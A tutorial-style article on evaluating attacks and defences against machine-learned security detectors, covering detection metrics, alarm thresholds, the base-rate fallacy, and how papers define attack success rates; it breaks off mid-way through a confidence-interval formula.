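# How to measure the effect of attacks and defences on machine-learned security detectors

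## Learned detectors and the two ways of attacking them

A machine-learned security detector is a program that classifies files, messages or network traffic as harmless or malicious, using patterns learned from labelled examples. Antivirus products use such detectors to catch malware (malicious software), mail services use them to catch spam and phishing, and companies use them to spot intruders on their networks. Attackers try to evade these detectors, and adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field's first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam message could fool a simple filter and leave the message readable.

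Designers usually test a classifier by counting its errors on data held back from training. The result is a fair prediction of later performance only if future inputs resemble the held-back data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that attackers break this assumption on purpose. The paper instead proposes a "what-if" analysis, in which the designer simulates plausible attacks before deploying the detector and measures how far its performance falls.

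### From a file to an alarm

Most learning algorithms work on lists of numbers, so a Windows program sent as an e-mail attachment must first be converted into such a list. A widely used method comes from EMBER, a series of public malware datasets. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's third version, which converts a Windows file into 2,568 numbers, called features. Some record how often each byte value occurs. Others represent the file's size, the entries in its headers, matches for 76 telling strings or string patterns, details of its digital signature, and warnings produced when software tries to parse it. This is static analysis, because the features can be extracted without running the program. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and records its behaviour.

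During training, a learning algorithm receives many such lists, each with a label, and adjusts a model until malicious files tend to get high scores and harmless files low ones. *EMBER* (2018), the paper that introduced the series, used LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The labels come from other detectors. Joyce and colleagues call a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and harmless if none does on a rescan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discard the rest. A detector's error rate is strictly the rate at which it disagrees with these labels, which can be wrong or change over time. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists this problem among the common pitfalls.

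Some models don't use the hand-made features. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), Raff, Barker and colleagues fed a neural network the raw bytes of the program. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes this network, MalConv. It reads up to two megabytes, padding shorter files and cutting off longer ones. Each byte becomes a vector of eight numbers, and 128 learned filters pass over the file in non-overlapping windows of 500 bytes. The network keeps only the strongest response of each filter, and the last layer combines these responses into a score. More recent raw-byte detectors use transformers, the architecture behind large language models (*Bytes to Threats*, 2026).

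With either kind of model, a threshold turns the score into a decision. If z is the file, φ(z) its features and s the model's scoring function, the detector raises an alarm when

s(φ(z)) ≥ t

where t is the threshold. For MalConv, *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) simply puts t at 0.5. *EMBER* reports a threshold of 0.871 for its own model, high enough that fewer than one harmless file in a thousand sets off an alarm. The right value depends on who has to deal with the alarms. Montaruli (2025), in *Adversarial Challenges and Defenses in ML-driven Cybersecurity Systems*, contrasts the volunteers and staff of a public software repository, who would drown in false alarms, with a company's security team that may put up with more of them in order to miss less.

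In a commercial product, the learned model is usually one of several stages. Vendors keep the details secret, but Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, infer that a typical product checks a file against signatures of known malware, then runs a static model, then a dynamic one. The static model can have two thresholds. The product treats files that score above the upper threshold as malicious and those below the lower one as harmless, and sends the rest to a sandbox for dynamic analysis. Most research tests attacks on a single model with a single threshold, so an attack that evades that model may still fail against the whole product.

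### Four outcomes and two rates

A file is either malicious or harmless, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Harmless file | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of malicious files that a detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless files that it flags.

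TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless files, and the detector flags 900 of the malicious files and 10 of the harmless ones. Its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 0.1%. Lowering the threshold might raise the counts to 960 and 100, which gives a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 1%. The model and its scores are the same in both cases. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A detector in use sits at one point on this curve, its operating point, which practitioners usually state as the FPR they allow. Neither rate depends on how common malware is, but the share of alarms that are false does.

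### Evasion and poisoning

Attackers can target a detector's input or its training data. In evasion, the attacker leaves the trained detector unchanged and modifies a malicious file until its score drops below the threshold. One simple way is to append bytes to the end of a program. Windows ignores these bytes when it runs the program, but a raw-byte model processes them like any others, unless they fall beyond its maximum input length.

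In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained detector is itself faulty. This is possible because developers collect new files from sources that outsiders can influence, and often get the labels from outside too. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes attackers who control the labels of their poisoned samples from those who can only add samples and must leave the labelling to others. An attacker may want to get a particular piece of malware past the detector, cause so many errors that the detector becomes useless, or plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness triggered by a mark the attacker chooses. In older papers, evasion is called an exploratory attack and poisoning a causative attack.

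### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli break knowledge of a detector into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters of the trained model. A white-box attacker knows all of them. Few real criminals know this much, but assuming that they do lets an evaluator look for the worst case. A black-box attacker has no such knowledge and works by trial and error, repeatedly changing a file, submitting it and looking at the response. The search is easier if the response includes the detector's score, which shows whether the last change helped, than if it gives only a verdict.

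Grey-box attackers fall in between. They may know the features and the type of model but not the training data. In that case, they train a substitute model on similar files and attack it, hoping the same attack will also work on the real detector.

The term "black-box" slightly overstates the attacker's ignorance, because even a black-box attacker needs a rough idea of what the detector looks at. Biggio and Roli observe, for example, that adding code that never runs does nothing against a detector that only watches running programs. An evaluation that describes its attack only as "black-box" therefore omits part of the set-up, namely what the attacker is assumed to know about the detector.

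### Feature space and problem space

Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. A feature-space attack alters the numbers that go into the model. The attacker starts from the features x = φ(z) and looks for a change δ, within set limits, that makes s(x + δ) as low as possible. The attack succeeds if the new score is below t. This notation follows *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). When the model is differentiable, as neural networks are, its gradient shows which way to move each number, and the search is fast.

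A feature-space attack may produce features that no file can have. Suppose the features include a file's size and the number of times each byte value occurs in it. The counts must add up to the size, so if an attack raises the size and leaves the counts unchanged, no file can match the result. Even when a matching file exists, the attacker has no general way to turn the features back into a program.

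A problem-space attack avoids this by changing the real object. The attacker applies a series of transformations T to the file and needs s(φ(T(z))) to fall below t. Each transformation tends to disturb several features at once. A new section full of innocent-looking text also changes the file's size, its section count and its byte statistics, and some of these side effects may push the score up. Pierazzi and colleagues ask every such attack to state four things:

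- which transformations the attacker can carry out;
- which behaviour of the program has to survive them;
- how the result would look to a human analyst;
- which ordinary clean-up steps, such as the removal of dead code, it can withstand.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) use one attack of each type on the same detector. Their feature-space attacker has white-box access and follows the gradient to shift every input value by up to a fixed amount. Their problem-space attacker sees only the detector's score. It reroutes function calls in the program through an added section padded with instructions that have no effect, and keeps the changes that lower the score. White-box access is commonly paired with feature-space attacks, and score-only access with problem-space attacks, but white-box attackers can also work on real files.

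The constraints are different outside malware. An intrusion detector classifies network traffic, which has to follow its protocol and varies so much between networks that a threshold chosen on one may not suit another. A phishing detector classifies web pages by their address, code or appearance, and a page altered to evade it still has to load properly and deceive a person.

### The effect of an attack is a difference

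A malicious file that passes without an alarm may owe its passage to the attacker, or the detector may have missed it anyway. Counting misses under attack cannot tell these cases apart. The effect of an attack is the difference between what the detector does with the attack and what it would have done without it. For evasion, at a fixed threshold, this is

effect = TPR without attack − TPR under attack

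In *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022) compare attacks using this quantity, which they call "detection decrease". In the worked example above, the detector flagged 900 of 1,000 malicious files. Suppose the attacker now modifies those 900 and the detector still flags 600. It misses 400 files in all, but it already missed 100 before the attack, so the attacker is responsible for 300 and the effect is 30 percentage points. *More Is Never Less* (2026) does not count malware that the detector misses without an attack as a success for the attacker, and neither do Li and colleagues.

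To measure evasion, the evaluator compares one detector's results on two versions of a file. Poisoning changes the detector rather than the files being tested, so the evaluator has to train the detector twice, with and without the corrupted data, and compare the results on the same files.

Either way, the result depends on the conditions of the test. The threshold matters because an attack that lowers a file's score from 0.95 to 0.80 succeeds if the threshold is 0.871 but fails if it is 0.5. The choice of test files also matters, because files that start just above the threshold need a smaller drop in score to evade detection than files that start far above it.

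Results also depend on the attacker's strength, which evaluators express as an attack budget, a limit on the changes, queries or time allowed. A detector that works when the attacker may add 1% to a file's size may fail at 10%, which is why Biggio and Roli want results over a range of budgets. The date of the data also affects results. Joyce and colleagues train on files from 52 weeks and test on files from the following 12. The same detector would probably catch less malware from two years later even if nobody attacked it (concept drift), so the baseline for measuring an attack would be lower.

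A defence adds a second comparison. Adversarial training, for instance, trains the detector on attacked files so that it learns to catch them. This also changes the scores of ordinary files, so the evaluator needs four detection rates instead of two. The following invented figures assume that both detectors run at an FPR of 0.1%.

| | TPR without attack | TPR under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 90% | 60% |
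| Defended detector | 84% | 78% |

The defence raises the detection rate by 18 points under attack and lowers it by 6 points without one. Comparing how far each detector's rate drops under attack (30 points without the defence, 6 with it) would overstate the improvement as 24 points, because the 6-point loss on clean data is counted as a benefit. By this measure, a detector that never raises an alarm would be perfectly robust, because its detection rate is already zero and cannot drop. When the FPR is held equal, the two detectors will also generally have different thresholds and catch different files, so the attacker does not start from the same set in both cases.

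The evaluator therefore starts by picking a metric, setting the threshold on files kept apart from the test set, and measuring the detector on clean data. The evaluator then specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, runs the attack, and counts the evasions. The evaluator must also check that the modified files still work and that no better attack was easily available. A poisoning study uses the paired training runs in place of modified files. If there is a defence, the evaluator repeats the measurements on the defended detector, using an attack designed against that particular defence (an adaptive attack). Finally, the evaluator tests on later data to see how long the results last, and uses shared benchmarks to compare the detector with others.

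## Choosing the detection metric and the alarm threshold

The same attack affects the usual measures of a detector's performance very differently, mainly because malicious files are rare in most places where detectors run. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. Attackers then disguise their malware, and 40% of the files that the detector would have caught get through, while the harmless files stay the same.

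| | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 950 | 570 |
| False negatives | 50 | 430 |
| False positives | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| True negatives | 989,010 | 989,010 |
| TPR | 95% | 57% |
| FPR | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 98.996% | 98.958% |
| Precision | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| F1 | 0.159 | 0.099 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.286 | 0.173 |

The detection rate has dropped by 38 percentage points. Accuracy has moved by 0.038 points.

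### Accuracy, precision and F1

Accuracy is the share of all files that the detector classifies correctly.

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Harmless files make up 99.9% of the total here, so accuracy depends mostly on how the detector classifies them. When the FPR stays the same, evasion lowers accuracy only by the drop in TPR times the share of files that are malicious, or 0.38 × 0.001. A program that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.9%, which is higher than the detector's.

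Arp and colleagues found that accuracy can also stay high while the TPR falls when no attacker is involved. They trained Android malware classifiers on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps, taking the malicious apps from Chinese app markets in one experiment and from Google Play in the next. In the second experiment, the accuracy of the Drebin classifier fell from 99.4% to 98.0%, but its TPR fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The first task had been easier because the classifier had partly learned to tell the app stores apart.

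Accuracy and F1 still dominate machine-learning research on security, according to Le's (2026) review of 151 works, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*. Le also finds that careful studies contradict each other when they rank intrusion detectors by accuracy. One puts random forests (collections of decision trees) first, at 99.9% against 98% for neural networks, while two others put different kinds of neural network first. Le attributes this to differences in evaluation design, which can change the result by more than the gap between the algorithms.

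Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

In the example, 950 of 10,940 alarms are correct, so staff have to check eleven or twelve files on average to find one that is malicious. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on the mix of malicious and harmless files. On a test set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor estimate of the precision staff will see in use.

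Some published precision figures are far higher than the share of alarms that fall on attack items. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) re-examined ThreaTrace, a detector that looks for intrusions in a graph of the processes, files and network connections on a computer. ThreaTrace's usual scoring method gave a precision of 93.8%, but only seven of its 994 alarms fell on items that its own labels mark as part of an attack. The method counts a labelled item as detected if any alarm lies within two steps of it in the graph, and ignores false alarms within two steps of a labelled item. Under these rules, the 994 alarms counted as 12,847 detections.

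F1 combines precision and TPR into one number, their harmonic mean.

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 does not count true negatives, so harmless files cannot swamp it as they swamp accuracy. But like precision, it depends on the mix of harmless and malicious files. In the example, the attack lowers F1 from 0.16 to 0.10, and on the balanced test set the same attack would lower it from 0.97 to 0.72. F1 also fixes how much a false alarm counts relative to a missed file, and few operators would choose that weighting. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a malware detector that compares a program's code with known samples. Between two of the thresholds it reports, the FPR on individual functions fell from 2.3% to 1.1%, while F1 rose only from 0.941 to 0.954.

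### The base-rate fallacy

A detector that catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files sounds good. People who conclude from this that most of its alarms are correct have ignored the base rate, the share of files that are malicious. If π is that share, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, to computer networks. It starts with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones.

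Axelsson then imagines a small organisation whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so π is 0.00002. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its FPR has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the TPR to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%. Raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces that share to 2%, and Axelsson expects that nobody will react to the alarms any more at that level.

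Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results in the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The best detectors came close to it, but several had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high. Axelsson admits that the assumed numbers of records and intrusions are subjective. The calculation also depends on what the detector classifies. Axelsson groups each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so an FPR of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day. If the detector classified single records, the same FPR would mean ten false alarms a day. An FPR therefore needs a stated unit, such as a file, a packet or an hour of traffic.

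In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (2024), Biggio writes that when attacks are very rare, even extremely low FPRs are typically unacceptable. The acceptable FPR depends on π. For the million files above, if the TPR stayed at 95%, an FPR of 0.1% would raise precision to 49%, and an FPR of 0.01% would raise it to 90%.

### Matthews correlation coefficient and area under the curve

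The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts.

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for results no better than chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. A detector cannot get a high MCC by never raising an alarm. Arp and colleagues prefer MCC to precision when a test set contains an unrealistically large share of malware, but such a test set can inflate MCC too. The example detector has an MCC of 0.94 on the balanced test set and only 0.29 among the million files.

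A single coefficient also cannot show which kind of error a detector makes. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested detectors that look for forged messages on the Controller Area Network (CAN), the wiring through which a car's control units communicate. About 3% of the messages were malicious. A model made of randomised decision trees had a higher MCC than a neural network (0.907 against 0.845), but it wrongly flagged 0.21% of harmless messages, while the neural network flagged only 0.09%. If the car maker tolerates an FPR of 0.1%, only the neural network qualifies at these thresholds, even though it misses 25% of malicious messages and the trees miss 11%.

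The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half.

AUC = P(s(malicious) > s(harmless)) + ½ P(s(malicious) = s(harmless))

The share of malware does not affect AUC. But AUC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%, and operators can use only a small part of that range. FPRs up to 0.1% account for a thousandth of the area, so a detector could catch no malware at those rates and still have an AUC of 0.999.

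Real detectors with similar AUCs can perform very differently at low false positive rates (FPRs). In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) compared several models on the 2018 version of EMBER. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had a slightly higher AUC than the raw-byte network MalConv (97.3% against 97.1%). When they counted only the area at FPRs up to 0.1%, MalConv had about a third of the maximum possible area and logistic regression had none. On a larger dataset from the security company Sophos, two models had AUCs of 98.4% and 99.8%. With thresholds meant to allow an FPR of 0.01%, the first caught 23% of malware and the second 90%.

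Evasion makes AUC even less informative. Many attackers stop changing a file as soon as it passes the detector, which leaves its score just below the threshold. If the threshold allows an FPR of 0.1%, such a file scores higher than about 99.9% of harmless files. An attack could therefore get every malicious file past the detector and leave the AUC close to 0.999. Measuring the area only up to a tolerable FPR, as Arp and colleagues recommend, removes most of this problem.

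### Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate

The remaining option is to fix the FPR at a level α that the operator can live with and report the TPR there.

TPR at FPR α = share of malicious files with s ≥ t(α)

Here t(α) is the lowest threshold at which the FPR does not exceed α. This metric captures the full effect of evasion, however rare malware is. According to Nguyen and colleagues, operators of malware detectors generally want an FPR of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less.

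The metric doesn't show how many alarms will be false, so a reader also needs the precision at a stated share of malware. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate of 80 harmless files for every malicious one on a network. At that ratio, a detector with a TPR of 95% has a precision of 54% at an FPR of 1% and 92% at an FPR of 0.1%. The metric also describes only one operating point. The ROC curves of two detectors can cross, so the detector that is better at an FPR of 1% may be worse at 0.1%, and an evaluation should give results at both rates.

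### How often researchers make these mistakes

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers for ten common errors. All 30 used machine learning prominently and had appeared at the four leading security conferences over ten years. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third joined the discussion to settle disagreements. If they were still unsure, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.832, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.8 counts as reliable.

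Two of the errors concern metrics. A paper uses inappropriate measures if its metrics don't account for the conditions of use, such as rare attacks or the need for a low FPR. It commits the base-rate fallacy if its metrics are reasonable but its interpretation of them doesn't account for the rarity of attacks. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a condensed version of the same study, reports that inappropriate measures were fully present in 33% of the papers and at least partly present in more than half. The base-rate fallacy was fully present in 10%.

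The team also wrote to 135 authors whose papers it had reviewed and got 49 replies. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that inappropriate measures are frequent in security research, and 77% said the same of the base-rate fallacy. The second figure is far above the reviewers' 10%, perhaps because the reviewers counted only errors that were clear from the paper or its data and code. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole field, since the 30 papers were not a random sample and the replies covered only 13 of them.

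### Which counts an attacker can move

Disguising malware turns true positives into false negatives. The attacker doesn't change the harmless files, so FP, TN and the FPR normally stay the same. For this reason, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) reported mainly the TPR in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, where they attacked six CAN detectors by altering only the malicious messages. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector degraded its performance by up to 60%. Attackers with less knowledge sometimes made their messages easier to detect, giving the attack a negative effect.

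Even if evasion leaves the FPR unchanged, it may already be too high. Before any evasion, one of the six detectors caught 89% of the messages in an attack that inserts random values, but only 45% of its alarms were correct, which the TPR under attack does not show. Evasion could also change the FPR of detectors that judge a message together with its neighbours, as five of the six do, because an altered malicious message could in principle change the verdict on a harmless one nearby. It is therefore safer to count the false positives again than to assume that they have not changed.

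Other attackers may want false alarms. Enough of them will wear out the staff or persuade the owner to switch the detector off. Axelsson repeats an old piece of security lore, that the best time to get round a building's alarm is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. For such an attack, the quantity to measure is

effect on false alarms = FPR under attack − FPR without attack

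Hossain and Moriano measured both kinds of attack on the CAN bus. They changed each of a message's eight data bytes, which range from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or at most 5. They computed the changes using the neural network, then tested the same altered messages on four detectors built from decision trees. They reported the attack success rate, here the share of altered messages that the detector misclassified, separately for harmless and malicious messages.

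At most 1.8% of the altered harmless messages set off an alarm, while in some tests more than 99% of the altered malicious messages went undetected. Hossain and Moriano conclude that the detectors resist false-alarm attacks well, but 1.8% is a lot given the base rate. In a recording with only 88 malicious messages, it amounts to 746 false alarms from a neural network that had previously raised none there. This comparison assumes that the altered harmless messages are still harmless to the car, which Hossain and Moriano do not claim.

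Their success rates also include errors that the detectors would have made without an attack. In the same recording, the neural network missed every altered malicious message, a success rate of 100%. But it had already missed all 88 malicious messages before the attack, so the attack had no effect. In another recording, a decision tree missed 273 of 15,195 malicious messages without an attack. It missed the same number under the weakest attack, which therefore had no effect despite its reported success rate of 1.8%. The strongest attack raised the number of misses to 14,433, or 95%, and caused nearly all of them.

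### Setting the threshold on held-out harmless files

To fix the FPR, the evaluator needs harmless files that were not used in training and are not in the test set. Suppose there are 100,000 of them and the target FPR is 0.1%. The evaluator runs the detector on all of them, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold just above the 101st score, so that 100 files set off an alarm. The evaluator then keeps this threshold when measuring TPR and FPR on the test set, with and without the attack.

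A common shortcut is to read the threshold off the test set's ROC curve. The FPR then matches the target exactly, which no operator can arrange in practice. Nguyen and colleagues write that all the earlier malware studies they knew of either did this or did not explain how they set the threshold. In their own experiments, the shortcut could change the TPR at a given FPR by more than 30% in relative terms, and the error generally grew as the FPR fell.

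With a threshold from held-out files, the FPR on the test set will differ from the target, and the evaluator has to report both. On the Sophos data, Nguyen and colleagues aimed for 0.09%, to be sure of staying under 0.1%. One model still reached 0.149%. The test set held 2.8 million harmless files, so chance is an unlikely cause, and the held-out files probably differed from the test files in some way. To penalise such overruns, they propose the score

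C = TPR − max(actual FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR

This model's TPR was 53% and its overrun was 49% of the target, which leaves a C of about 0.03. The penalty is severe and somewhat arbitrary, but readers who have both FPRs can apply a different one.

Some intrusion detectors use a simpler rule and set the threshold at the highest score in a period without attacks. If that period contains N scored inputs and later harmless inputs resemble them, the next harmless input exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(N + 1). The amount of data therefore determines the FPR. Moon and colleagues reduced this data for one detector without changing the model or its test scores, and the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

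Moon and colleagues inspected the code of nine intrusion detectors and found that four used the test set's attack labels to choose a threshold or a version of the trained model. When they repeated the choice without those labels for four model configurations, the ranking of the configurations stayed the same, but their scores dropped by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How many harmless files an FPR of 0.1% needs

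At an FPR of 0.1%, only one harmless file in a thousand raises a false alarm on average, so a small test set provides little evidence about the rate. The table assumes that the true FPR is exactly 0.1% and that the files are independent.

| Harmless files | Expected false positives | FPR measured in about 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% to 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.04% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |
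| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

With 1,000 files, there is a 37% chance of seeing no false positives. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the expected number of false positives, so ten times as many files make the estimate only about three times as precise. If some files are near-copies of each other, such as successive versions of one program, the estimate is less precise than the table shows. The same limits apply to the files used to set the threshold and to those used to test it.

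Nguyen and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the size of the test set times the FPR should be at least 100. The 2018 EMBER test set contains 100,000 harmless files, which is just enough for an FPR of 0.1% and far too few for 0.01%. Even the Sophos test set, with 4.2 million files in all, is too small for 0.001%, where the product is 42. Nguyen and colleagues still report results at that level, where their neural network's FPR is based on 12 false positives.

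### A new threshold for every defended model

Each trained model needs its own threshold, because adversarial training also shifts the scores of harmless files. A threshold that gives the original detector an FPR of 0.1% might give the defended one 0.5%. In the earlier example, the defended detector caught 84% of undisguised malware, compared with 90% for the undefended one. With the original detector's threshold, it might catch 91% and seem better than the undefended one even without an attack. Part of that gain would come from flagging more files overall, including five times as many harmless ones.

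The evaluator should set each model's threshold separately, using the same harmless files and the same target FPR. If the defence cleans up files before the model scores them, the harmless files must go through the same cleaning. For a product with several stages, the target applies to the FPR of the whole product. If any of three stages can raise the alarm and each has an FPR of 0.1%, the product's FPR can be as high as 0.3%. *SLIFER* (2024) tests such a chain of malware detectors. Tuning the thresholds together halved the decision-tree model's threshold, so this stage behaved differently from the same model used alone.

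Even with separate thresholds, the two models may have different FPRs on the test set, and at FPRs this low, small differences matter. One of the Sophos models caught 23% of malware at an actual FPR of 0.004% and 53% at 0.149%. A mismatch of that size between a defended and an undefended detector could raise the measured detection rate by 30 percentage points even if the defence had no effect.

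## How often evasion succeeds and what it costs the attacker

After setting the threshold, the evaluator runs the attack and counts the malicious files that the detector misses. The evaluator can calculate all the usual success rates from three counts: N, the number of malicious files in the test set; D, the number of those files that the detector flags before the attack; and E, the number of those D files that it no longer flags after the attack.

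attack success rate (ASR) = E / D

detection rate under attack = (D − E) / N

evasion rate over all malicious files = (N − D + E) / N

The ASR covers only files that the detector caught before the attack. The evasion rate also includes files that the detector missed from the start, and it equals 1 minus the detection rate under attack. The detection rate under attack is TPR × (1 − ASR), where the TPR is measured without attack, so a reader can calculate both rates from the TPR and the ASR.

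### A lower success rate with more missed malware

Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack on two detectors, using the same 1,000 malicious files.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Lost to the attack | 180 | 60 |
| ASR | 20% | 10% |
| Drop in detection rate | 18 points | 6 points |
| Missed under attack | 280 | 460 |
| Detection rate under attack | 72% | 54% |

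B has the better ASR, but it misses far more malware. One likely reason for the better ASR is that B flags only the most blatant malware, whose scores start far above the threshold and which is hard to disguise. Someone choosing between A and B should therefore compare detection rates under attack. The ASR is better suited to comparing several attacks on one detector, because D is then the same for every attack and all three rates rank the attacks the same way.

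Košťál and Jureček (2026) found something similar in a large experiment, reported in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They used five programs that automatically alter Windows malware, one of them in two versions, and kept the best result for each file. The detector was EMBER's decision-tree model, trained on data from 2018. They used two collections of malware, one sorted by family and the other by type, such as trojan or spyware.

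| | Sorted by family | Sorted by type |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 18,750 files | 25,204 files |
| ASR | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Undetected before the attack | 57.9% | 26.2% |
| Undetected after the attack | 92.5% | 93.5% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was higher on the first collection. But the share of undetected files rose by only 35 percentage points there, compared with 67 in the second collection, where the detector had caught a larger share of files before the attack.

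The ASR also leaves out detections that the alterations cause. In the first collection, 3,001 files that had passed unaltered set off an alarm after the programs changed them. Counting these, the detection rate under attack is 7.5%. An attacker who could test files first would have sent those 3,001 unaltered, and the rate would have been 0.7%. The formulas above assume that the attacker does this. An evaluator who alters every file also has to count the new detections.

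### One name, several denominators

Published success rates are hard to compare because authors use different denominators. *PhantomCall* (2026) presents an attack that adds dummy functions to a program to change its call graph, which records which functions call which. It uses the same definition of ASR as Li and colleagues, given above, in which the denominator is the number of files the detector flagged before the attack.

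*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines the ASR over the whole dataset, so an input that the model gets wrong without any change counts as a success for the attack. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) defines it as the share of malware samples classified as harmless, without restricting this to samples that the detector caught before. For detector B above, the ASR is 10% over the flagged files and 46% if every miss among the 1,000 files counts.

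*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) uses a different name, "untargeted evasion rate", for the share of all malware in the test set that evades detection. The attack also tries to make malware resemble a chosen category of harmless software. The paper reports how often this succeeds, both as a share of all malware and as a share of the samples that evaded detection. If half of the malware evades detection and half of that lands in the chosen category, the two figures are 25% and 50%.

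*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of successful evasions by the number of all files submitted to the detector. It reports an evasion rate of 77.36% for a malware family called Strab against an undefended detector. This is consistent with 41 evasions among 53 files, 47 of which the detector had flagged before the attack. The definition leaves unclear whether the 41 include the six files the detector had already missed. If they do, the attack success rate (ASR) over flagged files is 35/47, or 74%. If they do not, it is 41/47, or 87%.

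The same study measures recall, another name for the TPR, on a test set that contains each malicious file twice, once unaltered and once attacked. For the Mokes family, the undefended detector has a recall of 0.51 on this set even though 96% of the attacked files evaded it. Nearly all of its detections were of the unaltered copies.

Even an ASR with a clear denominator does not measure how much the detector caught before the attack. *PhantomCall* attacks MalConv, the raw-byte network, on 559 flagged files at an FPR of 0.1% and on 3,662 at an FPR of 1%. If both sets came from the same collection, as the description suggests, MalConv flagged at most 15% of that collection at the stricter threshold. The ASR is 100% at the stricter threshold and 98% to 99% at the looser one, depending on the search method. Although these rates are almost equal, MalConv lost 559 detections at the stricter threshold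 and at least 3,600 at the looser one.

Papers also differ in what they count as a success. In *Empirical Analysis*, a second program picks out the k files that look least like the training data and sends them to a human analyst. Under the paper's overall ASR, an attack succeeds only if the file passes the detector and is not among those k files. The result therefore depends on the analyst's workload, since a larger k makes the attack harder.

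All of these differences disappear if a paper prints N, D and E.

### How precise a success rate is

A success rate is an estimate, and for the ASR the sample size is D, which can be much smaller than the test set. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty. The method that produces it should give a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The best-known version, the Wald interval, is

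p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured rate, n the number of files and z = 1.96. It breaks down near 0% and 100%, where many evasion results lie. If every attack succeeds, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, whether the evaluator attacked ten files or ten thousand.

The Wilson interval, which NIST traces to 1927, avoids this. It consists of every possible true rate q that lies close enough to the measured rate:

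|p − q| ≤ z √(q(1 − q)/n)

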